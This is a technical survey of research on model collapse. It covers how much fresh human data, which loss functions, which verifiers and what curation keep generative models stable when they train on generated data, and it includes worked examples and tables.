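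*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the gap between a diffusion model's distribution and the human one when each generation trains on a constant share of fresh human data. It measures the gap by the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative errors in the model's probabilities over the human distribution. Mixing in a fresh share f multiplies this divergence by (1 − f)², and imperfect training then adds to it.

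If the training errors shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite, the divergence behaves like a discounted sum of past errors (up to constant factors and a bias term). With 10 percent fresh data, an error made ten rounds ago contributes 12 percent of its original size. If the errors never fall below some positive level, the divergence cannot vanish, no matter how many rounds of fresh data follow.

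As a rough guide, if each round adds the same error E and the same discounting applies, the total error levels off at 1.3E with 50 percent fresh data, 5.3E with 10 percent and 50E with 1 percent. Khelifa and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they simulated 20 generations with a ten-dimensional mixture of bell curves. The distribution spread out steadily with 10 percent fresh data and moderately with 50 percent, but stayed stable with 90 percent. Their theory covers only small training errors, and making errors that small may require exponentially more samples as the dimension of the data grows.

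Rare groups may need far more fresh data than these averages suggest. If 40 of the 128 training examples in Zhang and colleagues' experiments are fresh, and a group makes up 5 percent of the human data, the fresh examples include two from that group on average, and none in 13 percent of rounds. In one Fashion-MNIST test, bags made up 20 percent of the human data and noise was added to the generated data. Keeping the risk of losing half of the most typical bags below 20 percent took somewhere between 72 and 112 fresh images out of 128.

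### When models learn from one another

A company's training data may include text from other companies' models as well as its own. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent such a system as a network, with a link from each model to every model that trains on its output. Sources that never change, including human data and frozen models that once learned from it, are stable. A model is an unstable source if it keeps retraining and no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models.

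Wu and colleagues say that a model collapses if its error becomes unboundedly larger than that of a model trained on the same number of human examples. They prove that this happens exactly when the model is an unstable source itself or receives data from one, directly or through other models.

This makes the human share of a model's own training data a poor guide to its safety. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, while model B takes 90 percent of its data from people and 10 percent from A. In linear regression, A's expected squared error grows by about V per round, where V is the error that one round of sampling adds. B inherits a tenth of A's error, or a hundredth of its squared error, so B's squared error grows slowly but without limit, by about V/100 per round. If B instead took 10 percent of its data from people and 90 percent from itself, its squared error would level off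 at about 5.3V.

Adding one link between models can cause several of them to collapse. In an example by Wu and colleagues, a frozen model supplies data to four others, and none of them collapse. If the frozen model starts to retrain on the output of one of the four, these two form a closed loop, and all five eventually collapse, including one outside the loop that receives human data throughout.

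A model can train on generated data alone and remain stable if all its sources are stable or are trained only on stable ones. This fits the common practice of training a small "student" model on the output of a fixed "teacher", although the student can still inherit the teacher's mistakes.

The theorems cover linear regression and a broad class of estimators that minimise an average loss. They assume that old data is discarded after each round and that every link always supplies at least a minimum share of the data. A general-purpose language model that trains on the web receives human text, so it is not an unstable source in this sense. The danger would come from a group of models that keep retraining on one another's output without any human text, if their output then reaches the web.

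### Can one human data point prevent collapse?

In May 2026, Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point could prevent model collapse even if all other training data came from AI. In June, Caswell's *The internet is full of AI slop* (2026) presented the finding as a possible answer to the spread of generated text online. The underlying study, by Fariba Jangjoo, Giovanni di Sarra, Matteo Marsili and Yasser Roudi, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* on 14 May.

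An earlier version, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), explains the mathematics using exponential families, the same class of simple statistical models for which Dey and Donoho extended the accumulation bound. In each round, the researchers draw M examples from the latest model, add m examples from an outside source and fit the next model. The "single data point" is therefore one new outside example in every round, rather than one human example added once.

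They find that, for large M, the model keeps fluctuating. The long-run probability of each parameter setting is proportional to

e^(−2m·D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a model with those settings predicts the outside data. The number of generated examples, M, does not appear in the formula. Generating more of them slows the fluctuations but doesn't drown out the outside data.

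This result is surprising, but a model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be very inaccurate. Suppose a model of a fair coin receives one real flip per round. Under the formula, the model's long-run probability of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100 percent. The model never gets stuck at either extreme, but at any moment its estimate of the coin is no better than a random guess.

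With m real flips per round, the model has the same typical error as an estimate from 2m + 1 real flips. With a hundred real flips per round, its probability of heads is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points, however many flips the model generates. In this setting, accuracy depends on the number of fresh human examples per round rather than their share of the data. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb that one migrant per generation is enough to stop an isolated population from losing most of its genetic variety, whatever the population's size.

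One outside example per round does little to preserve the probabilities of rare events. If an event has a true probability of 1 percent, and each round includes one outside example and an enormous number of generated ones, the same formula implies that the model gives the event a probability below one in 10,000 about 85 percent of the time. To keep an event's probability typically within 50 percent of its true value, each round needs enough fresh data to contain the event about twice on average. For a word that appears once in every million words, that is about two million fresh words per round.

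Jangjoo and colleagues also show that regularization, which pulls a model's parameters towards preset values, can prevent collapse without any outside data. The model then fluctuates around those preset values, which may have little to do with human data. Regularization fails in some cases, such as their example of a model of random counts, which still ends up predicting only zeros unless it also receives outside data.

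The theory has not been tested on large language models. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports that the team found a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a class of two-layer probabilistic models, and hopes to test larger neural networks later. Marsili calls the process they studied "simple and stylised" in an account by ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where he works.

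Roudi made a stronger claim in King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, saying that one data point prevents models "from generating gibberish". The coin example casts doubt on this as a claim about quality, since a model can keep changing without ever being accurate. For language, one sentence per round could not preserve millions of rare facts and expressions.

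### Changing the training method instead

In September 2026, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that took a different approach. The researchers replaced cross-entropy, the loss that language models usually minimise in training, with Truncated Cross-Entropy. Under cross-entropy, a model learns from every token, including those it already predicts confidently. Truncated Cross-Entropy gives these confident predictions less weight, so that training concentrates on less predictable text.

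This could slow a loop because earlier models favour likely tokens, so their output trains later models further on what they already predict well. According to Parker, models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as large a share of generated data before showing signs of collapse.

The study is closer to practical language modeling than the one on exponential families, but it supports only the more modest claim that the method delays collapse without eliminating it. The benefit also depends on how much generated data ordinary training can tolerate. If that limit were 20 percent, a factor of 2.3 would raise it to 46 percent. The factor comes from experiments rather than a theorem, so it may differ for larger models or other mixtures of data.

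### Where the results agree

The theories of retraining with fresh data are compatible once keeping the gap bounded is distinguished from closing it. Keeping it bounded takes a steady supply of fresh human data, even a small one, provided that training errors stay small and none of the generated data come from an unstable source. Closing it also requires that sampling and training errors shrink towards zero and that the combined weight of the fresh data grows without limit. Achieving either goal does not guarantee that a particular rare case survives the next few rounds, which depends on how many fresh examples of it each round contains.

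All of these results assume that the fresh data represent the human distribution. If the new human text leaves out a dialect, even Hardt's ideal loop will converge to a distribution without it. Mislabelled data can also make the fresh share smaller than intended. If a developer counts 10 percent of the training data as fresh, but half of that is unrecognised output from the latest model, the true share is only 5 percent. In a growing pool, about 72 percent of the original gap remains after 1,000 rounds with 5 percent fresh data, compared with 52 percent with 10 percent.

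## Whether a small share of generated data weakens scaling

Generated data can also weaken scaling within a single training run, so each additional batch improves the model less than a batch of human data would.

### What a scaling law predicts

Test loss usually falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters and training data. A common formula for this curve is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the test loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other letters, which are constants, to a series of small training runs. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to models with 14 to 600 million parameters and found a β of about 0.435. At that value, doubling the data cuts the last term by 26 percent,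 and cutting it to a tenth takes about 200 times as much data.

Generated data could lower β, so that the loss falls more slowly, or raise E, so that it levels off at a higher value.

### Why more data cannot restore a missing tail

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts with a learner that memorises facts. The i-th most common fact appears with probability proportional to i^(−s), where s is above 1. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern. The learner gets a fact right only if it appeared in the training data, so its test error is the probability that a fact drawn at random from the human distribution is missing from that data.

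After T examples of human data, the learner has usually seen the facts whose probability is above 1/T, which are about the T^(1/s) most common ones. The rarer facts leave an error proportional to T^(−(1−1/s)). With s = 1.5, the error falls as T^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves it.

If the examples come from a model that produces only the k most common facts, the rarer facts never appear, however many examples are drawn. The learner's error therefore cannot fall below the combined probability of those rarer facts in human data, which is roughly proportional to k^(−(s−1)). With s = 1.5 and k = 1,000, this minimum is 2.4 percent. The table gives the learner's error for this case and for a mixture in which 1 percent of the examples are human.

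| Training examples | All human | All generated | 99% generated, 1% human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 2.4% | 0.44% |

The generated data work as well as human data until the training set reaches roughly k^s examples, about 32,000 here. A developer who tested them only on smaller sets would therefore miss the plateau in error that follows. With a human share π, this plateau ends at around k^s/π examples, or 3.2 million in the table. After that, the error falls at its normal rate, but only the human examples contribute, so a billion mixed examples are worth 10 million human ones.

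Top-k and nucleus sampling create such a cutoff on purpose, and finite samples create one by accident. A generator that has seen T₀ examples knows facts only down to a rank of about T₀^(1/s), so a model trained on its output can't do better than the generator, however much output it gets. A low temperature has a milder effect, because it makes the tail thinner without cutting it off. At a temperature of 0.9, s rises from 1.5 to 1.67, and cutting the error to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as much data instead of 1,000. (The paper gives the thinner tail a smaller exponent, but a slower decline requires a larger one.)

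Dohmatob and colleagues saw similar curves when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Wikipedia text and then on its own continuations. Adding data from the first generated dataset helped less than adding human data, and adding data from the second helped much less still. Mixing in 2 percent of the original text removed much of the damage. The researchers used nucleus sampling at 90 percent and a temperature of 0.9, so the experiment combines the effects of selection and sampling loss.

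The theorem on mixtures assumes that each question has a single right answer, as in arithmetic. Most text can continue in many ways, and a model trained on a mixture learns the mixture's probabilities. A few human examples can restore a missing fact but cannot correct wrong probabilities. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that the error then cannot fall below the distance between the mixed and the human distribution.

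### A floor from one example in a thousand

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, work out this limit for regression. Human outputs follow one set of weights, w\*, plus noise. Generated outputs follow slightly different weights, w\* + δ. A developer fits a single model to both kinds of data, a share p of which is generated. With plenty of data, the fitted weights approach

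(1 − p)·w\* + p·(w\* + δ) = w\* + p·δ

When a share p of the training data is generated, the test error levels off at p²c², where c² is the average squared gap between generated and human outputs, leaving noise aside. More data of the same mixture cannot lower the error below that level. According to the abstract, a generated share of one in a thousand can be enough to cause model collapse, but the formula contains no threshold, so any fixed share above zero keeps the error from falling to zero.

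The error floor can be small, for example when estimating an average. Suppose the data have a variance of 1, and a share p comes from a source whose mean is off by d. With n data points, the expected squared error is 1/n + p²d², so the error approaches a floor of p²d² as n grows. If p is 0.001 and d is 1, the floor is one millionth.

| Data points | Error, all human | Error, one in a thousand generated |
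|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| 100 million | 0.00000001 | 0.00000101 |

Ordinary sampling error takes a million data points to fall to the level of the floor. By the theorem, more data is practically useless beyond a few million points, but by then the estimate is off by only a thousandth of a standard deviation. The two errors are equal at 1/(p²d²) data points. For the same d, that is 100 data points if 10 percent of the data is generated, and 11 if 30 percent is. The theorem's limit therefore matters much more when a large share of the data is generated than when only a trace is.

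The floor may be even lower for language models, because they can learn to produce both human and generated documents, while a regression model has to compromise between two sets of weights. If a language model learns the mixture perfectly, every human document keeps at least 1 − p of its original probability, so the loss on the whole document rises by at most −ln(1 − p). With p = 0.001, the increase is at most about 0.001 per document, or two millionths per token in a 500-token document.

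Real models do not learn mixtures perfectly and can lose more. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dohmatob and colleagues observed collapse with as little as 1 percent generated text when they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple stories.

*Strong Model Collapse* also examines model size, using a simplified neural network in which the width of a random projection stands in for the number of parameters. Larger models can make collapse worse up to the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit every training example exactly. Beyond the threshold, larger models may reduce collapse but do not eliminate it. The threshold rises with the size of the dataset. Large language models usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters, so they are probably below the threshold, where greater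 size can worsen collapse, if the simplified theory applies to them at all.

### What changes over generations

Schaeffer and colleagues object to the claim that collapse persists unless the generated share of the data shrinks to zero. They cite the accumulation results, in which test loss stays bounded even as the human share approaches zero. The dispute is more about definitions than mathematics, because a loss that stops falling is bounded but still counts as collapse under the scaling definition.

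Schaeffer and colleagues have a stronger point about realistic conditions. They expect developers to keep improving filters and new models to write better text. In the example of the average, better filters lower p and better models lower d, and the floor falls with the square of each. Schaeffer and colleagues still forecast that generated data may change scaling laws in ways nobody can yet specify. It could relieve a shortage of training data while making the curve less favourable.

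The floor also depends on the generated data always coming from the same flawed source. If each new model replaces that source, and the rest of the data is fresh human data, the error is multiplied by p in each round, as in Hardt's ideal loop. With p = 0.1 and d = 1, the squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and then to 0.000001. A corollary in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, describes this decline. The error can therefore have a floor in each training run and still approach zero over many runs, though the floor falls much more slowly if developers keep training on old generated data.

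### The number and the proportion of human examples

The theorem on regression concerns the proportion of generated data, but the number of human examples matters too. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, had it write 100,000 answers and kept the 55,000 that were no longer than 512 tokens. They then trained new models on mixtures of human and generated examples, varying both the number of human examples and the proportion of generated ones.

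The number of human examples, suitably transformed, explained 59 percent of the variation in test loss by itself, and the proportion of human examples explained 34 percent by itself. Each improved the prediction even when the other was already included.

With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding generated examples lowered the test loss, and adding about 1,000 worked best. With more human examples than that, adding generated data almost always raised the loss. Some purely human datasets did better than mixtures with ten times as many human examples. A developer with plenty of human data might therefore gain more by removing generated examples than by paying for new human ones.

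Estimating an average can show why the scarcity of human data matters. Suppose the average of the generated data is off by 0.05. With 100 human data points, adding 10,000 generated ones cuts the expected squared error from 0.01 to about 0.0026, because a smaller systematic error replaces a larger random one. With 10,000 human data points, the same addition raises the error from 0.0001 to about 0.0007.

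In the experiment, the generated examples probably also carried information from human examples missing from the small training sets, because the model that wrote them had been fine-tuned on HelpSteer2. A developer with only 500 human examples in total would not have this extra information and might gain less.

### Measurements with rewritten web text

Many developers now add generated text to their training data on purpose. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that several organisations spend heavily on rewriting web pages with language models, and that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data in developing GPT-5. Rewriting differs from the loop in most collapse experiments because every generated document starts from a different human-written one, which preserves much of the variety of subjects.

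Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, each for a single generation. A model with 7 billion parameters generated three kinds of text: web pages rewritten in clear, well-structured English, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web.

Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, but a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds web text reached the same test loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. The best share of clear rewrites was consistently about 30 percent. Rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter model were more useful than those from a 3-billion-parameter model, but those from a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than those from the 8-billion one.

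Training on textbook chapters alone gave a clearly higher loss than training on web text, which Kang and colleagues interpret as a sign of model collapse. But the pattern does not fit a loss floor very well. A floor should matter more as data grow, but the textbooks did the most harm when data were limited, and a mixture with one third textbooks gave a lower loss than pure web text after about 20 billion tokens.

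Kang and colleagues also estimated E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts that generated data raises E. The estimates were lower for every mixture than for web text alone, although they extrapolate far beyond the models that Kang and colleagues trained.

The theorem and the estimates can both be right, because the theorem assumes that the human training data match the test data. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on Wikipedia and a varied collection of other texts. If, for example, the web data were off by 0.1 in one direction and the rewrites by 0.2 in the other, their systematic errors would cancel in a mixture that is one third rewrites. This could explain why intermediate shares of generated data worked best. The explanation is uncertain, because when Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies,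 the web data were closer to the test texts than the generated data were.

Qin and colleagues estimated how much a paraphrase is worth relative to a new human document. In their formula, D′ paraphrased tokens count as η·D′ fresh ones, where η lies between 0 and 1 and falls as paraphrases are added. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted values imply that unlimited paraphrases are worth at most as much as fresh data about 18 times the size of the original data for a model with 50 million parameters, 0.7 times for one with 600 million and 0.03 times for one with 7 billion. They conclude that paraphrasing does not help models with 7 billion parameters or more, though their largest model was less than a tenth of that size. Because η cannot be negative, the formula cannot represent harm from paraphrases.

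Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (October 2026) tested a much larger model in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They let E depend on the rewritten share of the data and counted the compute used to generate the rewrites as part of the budget. Their formula, fitted to small runs, predicted that the best share for general text was under 10 percent at the smallest budget and 32 percent at one about 3,300 times larger. They then trained 22-billion-parameter models at the larger budget with shares of 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent. The 32 percent share gave the lowest loss, which was within 1.1 percent of the forecast.

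The table shows some of the results in bits per byte, a form of test loss in which lower is better. The rewriter, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters and took about ten times as much computation to train.

| Test text | No rewrites | 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Wikipedia articles (M2D2) | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Posts from 4chan | 1.162 | 1.023 | 0.952 |
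| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The new model beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, so the rewriter's ability did not limit the new model's. But about a third of the average gain from rewrites came from programming languages. The human training text was educational web pages, while SmolLM2 had also learned from large collections of code. On general web pages, rewrites made almost no difference.

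This narrows the disagreement with Qin and colleagues, who tested their models on held-out documents from the same collection as the training data. Paraphrases may add little for a large model when the test text resembles the training text, but help a great deal when the rewriting model can add information that the training text lacks.

Roberts and colleagues also tested a rewriter with little outside knowledge. They trained it on the same 5 billion human tokens as the new model, gave it the same number of parameters and taught it to rewrite using only 1,000 examples from a stronger model. For models with 3 billion parameters, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent to 71 percent as the computing budget grew eightfold. At every size they tried, mixtures with rewrites beat the best run on human text alone. The runs on human text alone repeated the same text, which began to harm the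 models after about three passes, so the result doesn't mean rewrites are as good as new human text.

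## What filtering and human choice do to the loop

People usually filter generated data before a model trains on it. Users post the outputs they like and discard the rest, and developers check model-written text before training on it. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the *Nature* article on collapse, told Communications of the ACM that this sorting improves the data because people leave out text that is false or makes no sense. In the same Communications article, Pablo Villalobos of the research institute Epoch AI wondered whether careful curation could create a "virtuous circle", in which each model writes better training data for the next. That depends on what the selection favours. Checking for correctness can supply facts that the model lacked, while selecting by taste teaches the next model what people like at the expense of everything else.

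### Right answers that a model cannot pick out

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to find the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Ordinary software can compute these exactly, so every answer is easy to check. After 200,000 examples, the model's first guess was within 1 percent of the truth for 20.2 percent of matrices. When it listed 50 candidate answers for each matrix, it often included a right answer without ranking it first. At least one candidate was right for 60.4 percent of matrices, but its top-ranked candidate was right for only 19.2 percent.

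Feng and colleagues then trained new models on up to 10 million of the generator's first guesses. Without a filter, the new models did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data. When the researchers kept only the guesses within 1 percent of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

### What a verifier must get right

A verifier can be far from perfect. Suppose a share p of the generated answers is wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − p)·φ is greater than p·ψ, which is the same as

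p < p\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a class of two-label problems with unlimited data, the next model is always right if p, the share of wrong answers, is below p\* and always wrong if it is above. The threshold p\* depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ, the rates at which the verifier keeps wrong and right answers. A verifier can therefore throw away many right answers as long as it throws away a large enough share of the wrong ones. If 80 percent of answers are wrong, it must keep right answers more than four times as often as wrong ones. A verifier that keeps half of the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones meets this condition, since it would reduce 1,000 answers to 100 right and 80 wrong ones.

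The eigenvalue model needed even less from the filter. With 10 million samples, the new model overtook its generator at a p\* of about 0.65, when the filter kept every right answer and 54 percent of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the remaining answers were right. Beating a generator that is right a fifth of the time is easier than reaching perfect accuracy. Wrong eigenvalues also differ from one another, whereas with two labels all the wrong answers are the same.

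A model that generates good text is not necessarily good at selecting text for training. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, had it summarise all of the articles, and compared three ways of selecting its summaries for training. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked no better than random selection. Keeping the summaries to which Llama 2 itself gave the highest probability worked better, probably because this favoured articles that were easy to learn from. Keeping the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones worked best, and training on the top eighth by this measure produced a better model than training on the whole set of human summaries.

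That last result shows that generated text can be better training material than the human text it imitates. But the selection used a human summary of every article, so the result doesn't show that a developer can do without the human text.

### Weak answers from outside

Filtering can only keep correct answers that the model already produces sometimes. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) adds a second source of answers for the questions the model fails to answer correctly. In each round, the model tries every question several times and a checker keeps the correct answers. The remaining questions go to an outside labeller, such as a person or another system, which needs to answer only a fixed share β of them correctly. The labeller's answers enter the training set unchecked.

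The loop still converges to a model that answers almost everything correctly. If β is 10 percent, the labeller solves about a tenth of the open questions each round. The next model gives those answers often enough for the checker to find them among repeated attempts, so they accumulate in the training data. By the theorem, 74 rounds are enough to bring the model to 99 percent accuracy.

This requires a checker that never errs and a model that reproduces its training answers exactly. It also requires human labellers whose success rate does not fall when only the hardest questions remain. That last condition is demanding, but Amin and colleagues argue that improved models could help the labellers keep up.

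They tested the method with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The looped versions went through five rounds.

| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| All of the model's own answers | 15.3 | 19.4 |
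| Only its correct answers | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Its correct answers plus outside answers | 44.6 | 32.8 |

Without a filter, the model got worse on both tasks. Filtering alone reversed this and matched or beat training on human solutions. The outside answers helped clearly in mathematics but hardly at all in programming, which had only 374 training problems. The "outside" labeller was another copy of Gemma 2 with a fixed number of attempts, and the experimenters used the answer key to pick out its correct answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence for putting effort into hard questions than for the claim about unchecked labels.

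### Where an imperfect verifier leads

Most text can't be checked against a known correct answer, so a verifier's own biases affect what it accepts. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression with a verifier that accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the verifier's prediction. They prove that the loop converges to the verifier's own estimate, which they call its "knowledge center". A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the estimate the model converges to.

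In the height example, suppose the true average is 170 cm, but the verifier uses 172 cm and rejects generated heights far from it. Retraining on the remaining heights moves the model's average toward 172 cm. A model that starts at 175 cm will improve until it is 2 cm off, while one that starts at 171 cm will get worse. Early gains are therefore poor evidence that a filtered loop will keep improving.

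Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits. They trained an image model on only 500 digits, and in each round kept the 10% of its output that a second network, trained on 60,000 digits, rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the model's FID (a measure of image quality where lower is better) was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000. When the second network had trained on fewer real digits, the image model stopped improving sooner or even got worse. Filtering gave the image model much of the information the second network had learned from digits the image model never saw, but could not add information the second network lacked.

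### Choice as optimization

When people select outputs by taste, the loop has no correct answer to approach. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they prefer. The dataset JourneyDB collects only these enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each model trains on such choices from the previous model.

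They give each output x a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it. A user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to its appeal, e^r(x). If one picture has an appeal of 4 and another 1, the user picks the first 80 percent of the time. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the next model's probabilities are

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x)·H(x)

where H(x) is above 1 for outputs that win more than their share of choices and below 1 for those that win less. It never exceeds K. When users choose among very many outputs, H(x) becomes the output's appeal divided by the average appeal of everything the model produces.

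Suppose a model draws landscapes in fog, in daylight or at sunset, and these have an appeal of 1, 2 and 4 respectively. They make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of human pictures, so the average appeal is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. In the first round, the share of sunsets is multiplied by their appeal divided by the average, 4/1.6, and grows from 10 to 25 percent. The last column gives the chance that two random pictures are of different kinds.

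| Round | Fog | Daylight | Sunset | Average appeal | Two pictures differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.60 | 54% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% | 2.13 | 66% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35.3% | 47.1% | 2.76 | 62% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.5% | 68.1% | 3.30 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 90.9% | 3.81 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 3.99 | 0.6% |

Variety between kinds of output rises at first, because the best-liked kind began as the rarest, and then it disappears. Ferbach and colleagues prove that average appeal rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance in appeal. The improvement therefore depends on differences in appeal between outputs, and it stops when only the best-liked kind is left. Variety within that kind can survive, because equally appealing outputs keep their relative shares.

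Repeatedly training a model on the outputs people choose is a form of optimization, even if nobody intends it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings, maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of choice among very many outputs produce exactly the same model as this method does with a penalty weight of 1/t, so the penalty gets weaker with every round.

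Sampling loss has no such objective, so the output that becomes most common in one run may vanish in another. Selection by preference shifts the model in the same direction in every run. The table above assumes unlimited samples, so larger samples would not slow this shift. Sampling loss corresponds to genetic drift in population genetics, and selection by preference corresponds to natural selection.

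Stronger selection also narrows the outputs faster. With two pictures to choose from, the share of sunsets rises from 10 to 14.6 percent in the first round. With four, it rises to 18.7 percent, and with very many, to 25 percent. In the height model, keeping the middle 90 percent of generated heights leaves 62 percent of the variance after one round, while keeping only the middle half leaves 14 percent.

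A selection rule can reduce variety even when variety is not one of its criteria. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model on its own output for ten rounds, using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. When they rewarded pictures that a classifier took for aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. They then rewarded any picture that the classifier could label with confidence, whatever its class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes became more unequal.

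### How human data stop the narrowing

Mixing human data into every round keeps the favourite from taking over completely. If a share h of each training set is human, every kind of output keeps at least h times its human share, however little people like it. The landscape model settles at these shares:

| Human data in each round | Fog | Daylight | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
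| 10% | 8.0% | 5.9% | 86.1% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 26.3% | 35.5% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Even when half the training data is human-made, the model draws more than three times as many sunsets as people do. The ideal loop would eventually close this gap without selection, but each round of choices reopens it, so part of it is permanent.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can drift, but it applies only if the generated share of the data is small. For choices among four pictures, that share must be below a quarter. If it is a tenth, their argument implies that no output can become more than 1.5 times as probable as it is in the human data. In their experiment with the confident classifier, where two thirds of the data were human, the ten classes stayed about equally common, and the average reward still rose somewhat before levelling off.

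Human data offer less protection when someone manipulates the choices. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) found that malicious selections could disrupt a model's alignment with its users' preferences, and that adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to prevent this.

### A filter that knows only part of the world

Selection can narrow a model even when its operators want variety, if they judge the output against a lopsided sample. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to share patient records might keep the generated scans that most resemble those of its own patients and reject scans typical of other hospitals as errors. Qiao and colleagues' theorem on vanishing variance under accumulation covers this kind of filter, and they also tested the filter on image models.

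In one experiment, ten parties each held a collection of real photographs skewed towards certain classes. In every round, filters used these local collections to choose a quarter of the generated images, which joined a growing pool under a fixed training budget. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, choosing the images nearest to the centre of the local collection did worse than choosing at random, with an FID of 116 compared with 106 and recall of 0.35 compared with 0.48. When each party held a representative sample, the same kinds of filter helped.

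The damage depends on the data. On photographs of faces, every filter beat random selection in both FID and recall. Qiao and colleagues suggest that even a biased collection of faces shows what a face looks like. They also built a shared reference from all ten collections without exchanging the photographs themselves. Filters based on it lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 85 or 71, depending on the version. The usual filters had failed there because of the reference they used, so changing the reference was an alternative to abandoning selection.

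### When curation among several models backfires

For a single model, more curation reliably produces outputs its users like better. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that more curation can fail to have this effect when models train on one another's output.

Suppose a caption model and an image model learn from each other, and users choose vivid captions, which also happen to be short. In each round, their choices add one unit of vividness and remove one unit of length. The exchange with the image model also carries over part of the current deviations from the starting values. It adds half of the deviation in length to next round's vividness, and it adds 60 percent of the deviation in length plus half of the deviation in vividness to next round's length. Vividness first rises by 1, but captions keep getting shorter, which lowers vividness. After about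 eight rounds, vividness is below its starting value, and it settles at −0.67 even though users favoured vivid captions in every round.

(Zhang and colleagues give an example with the same reversal, but their two models influence each other so strongly that the loop would run away from its stable point. The weaker links here let it settle.)

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one image model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each model trained on half human-made pictures and half curated generated ones. The researchers then raised the curated share for the warm model from 50 to 60 percent. This made its pictures more appealing to its own users as long as at most 30 percent of its generated data came from the cool model. Above 30 percent, the extra curation made them less appealing.

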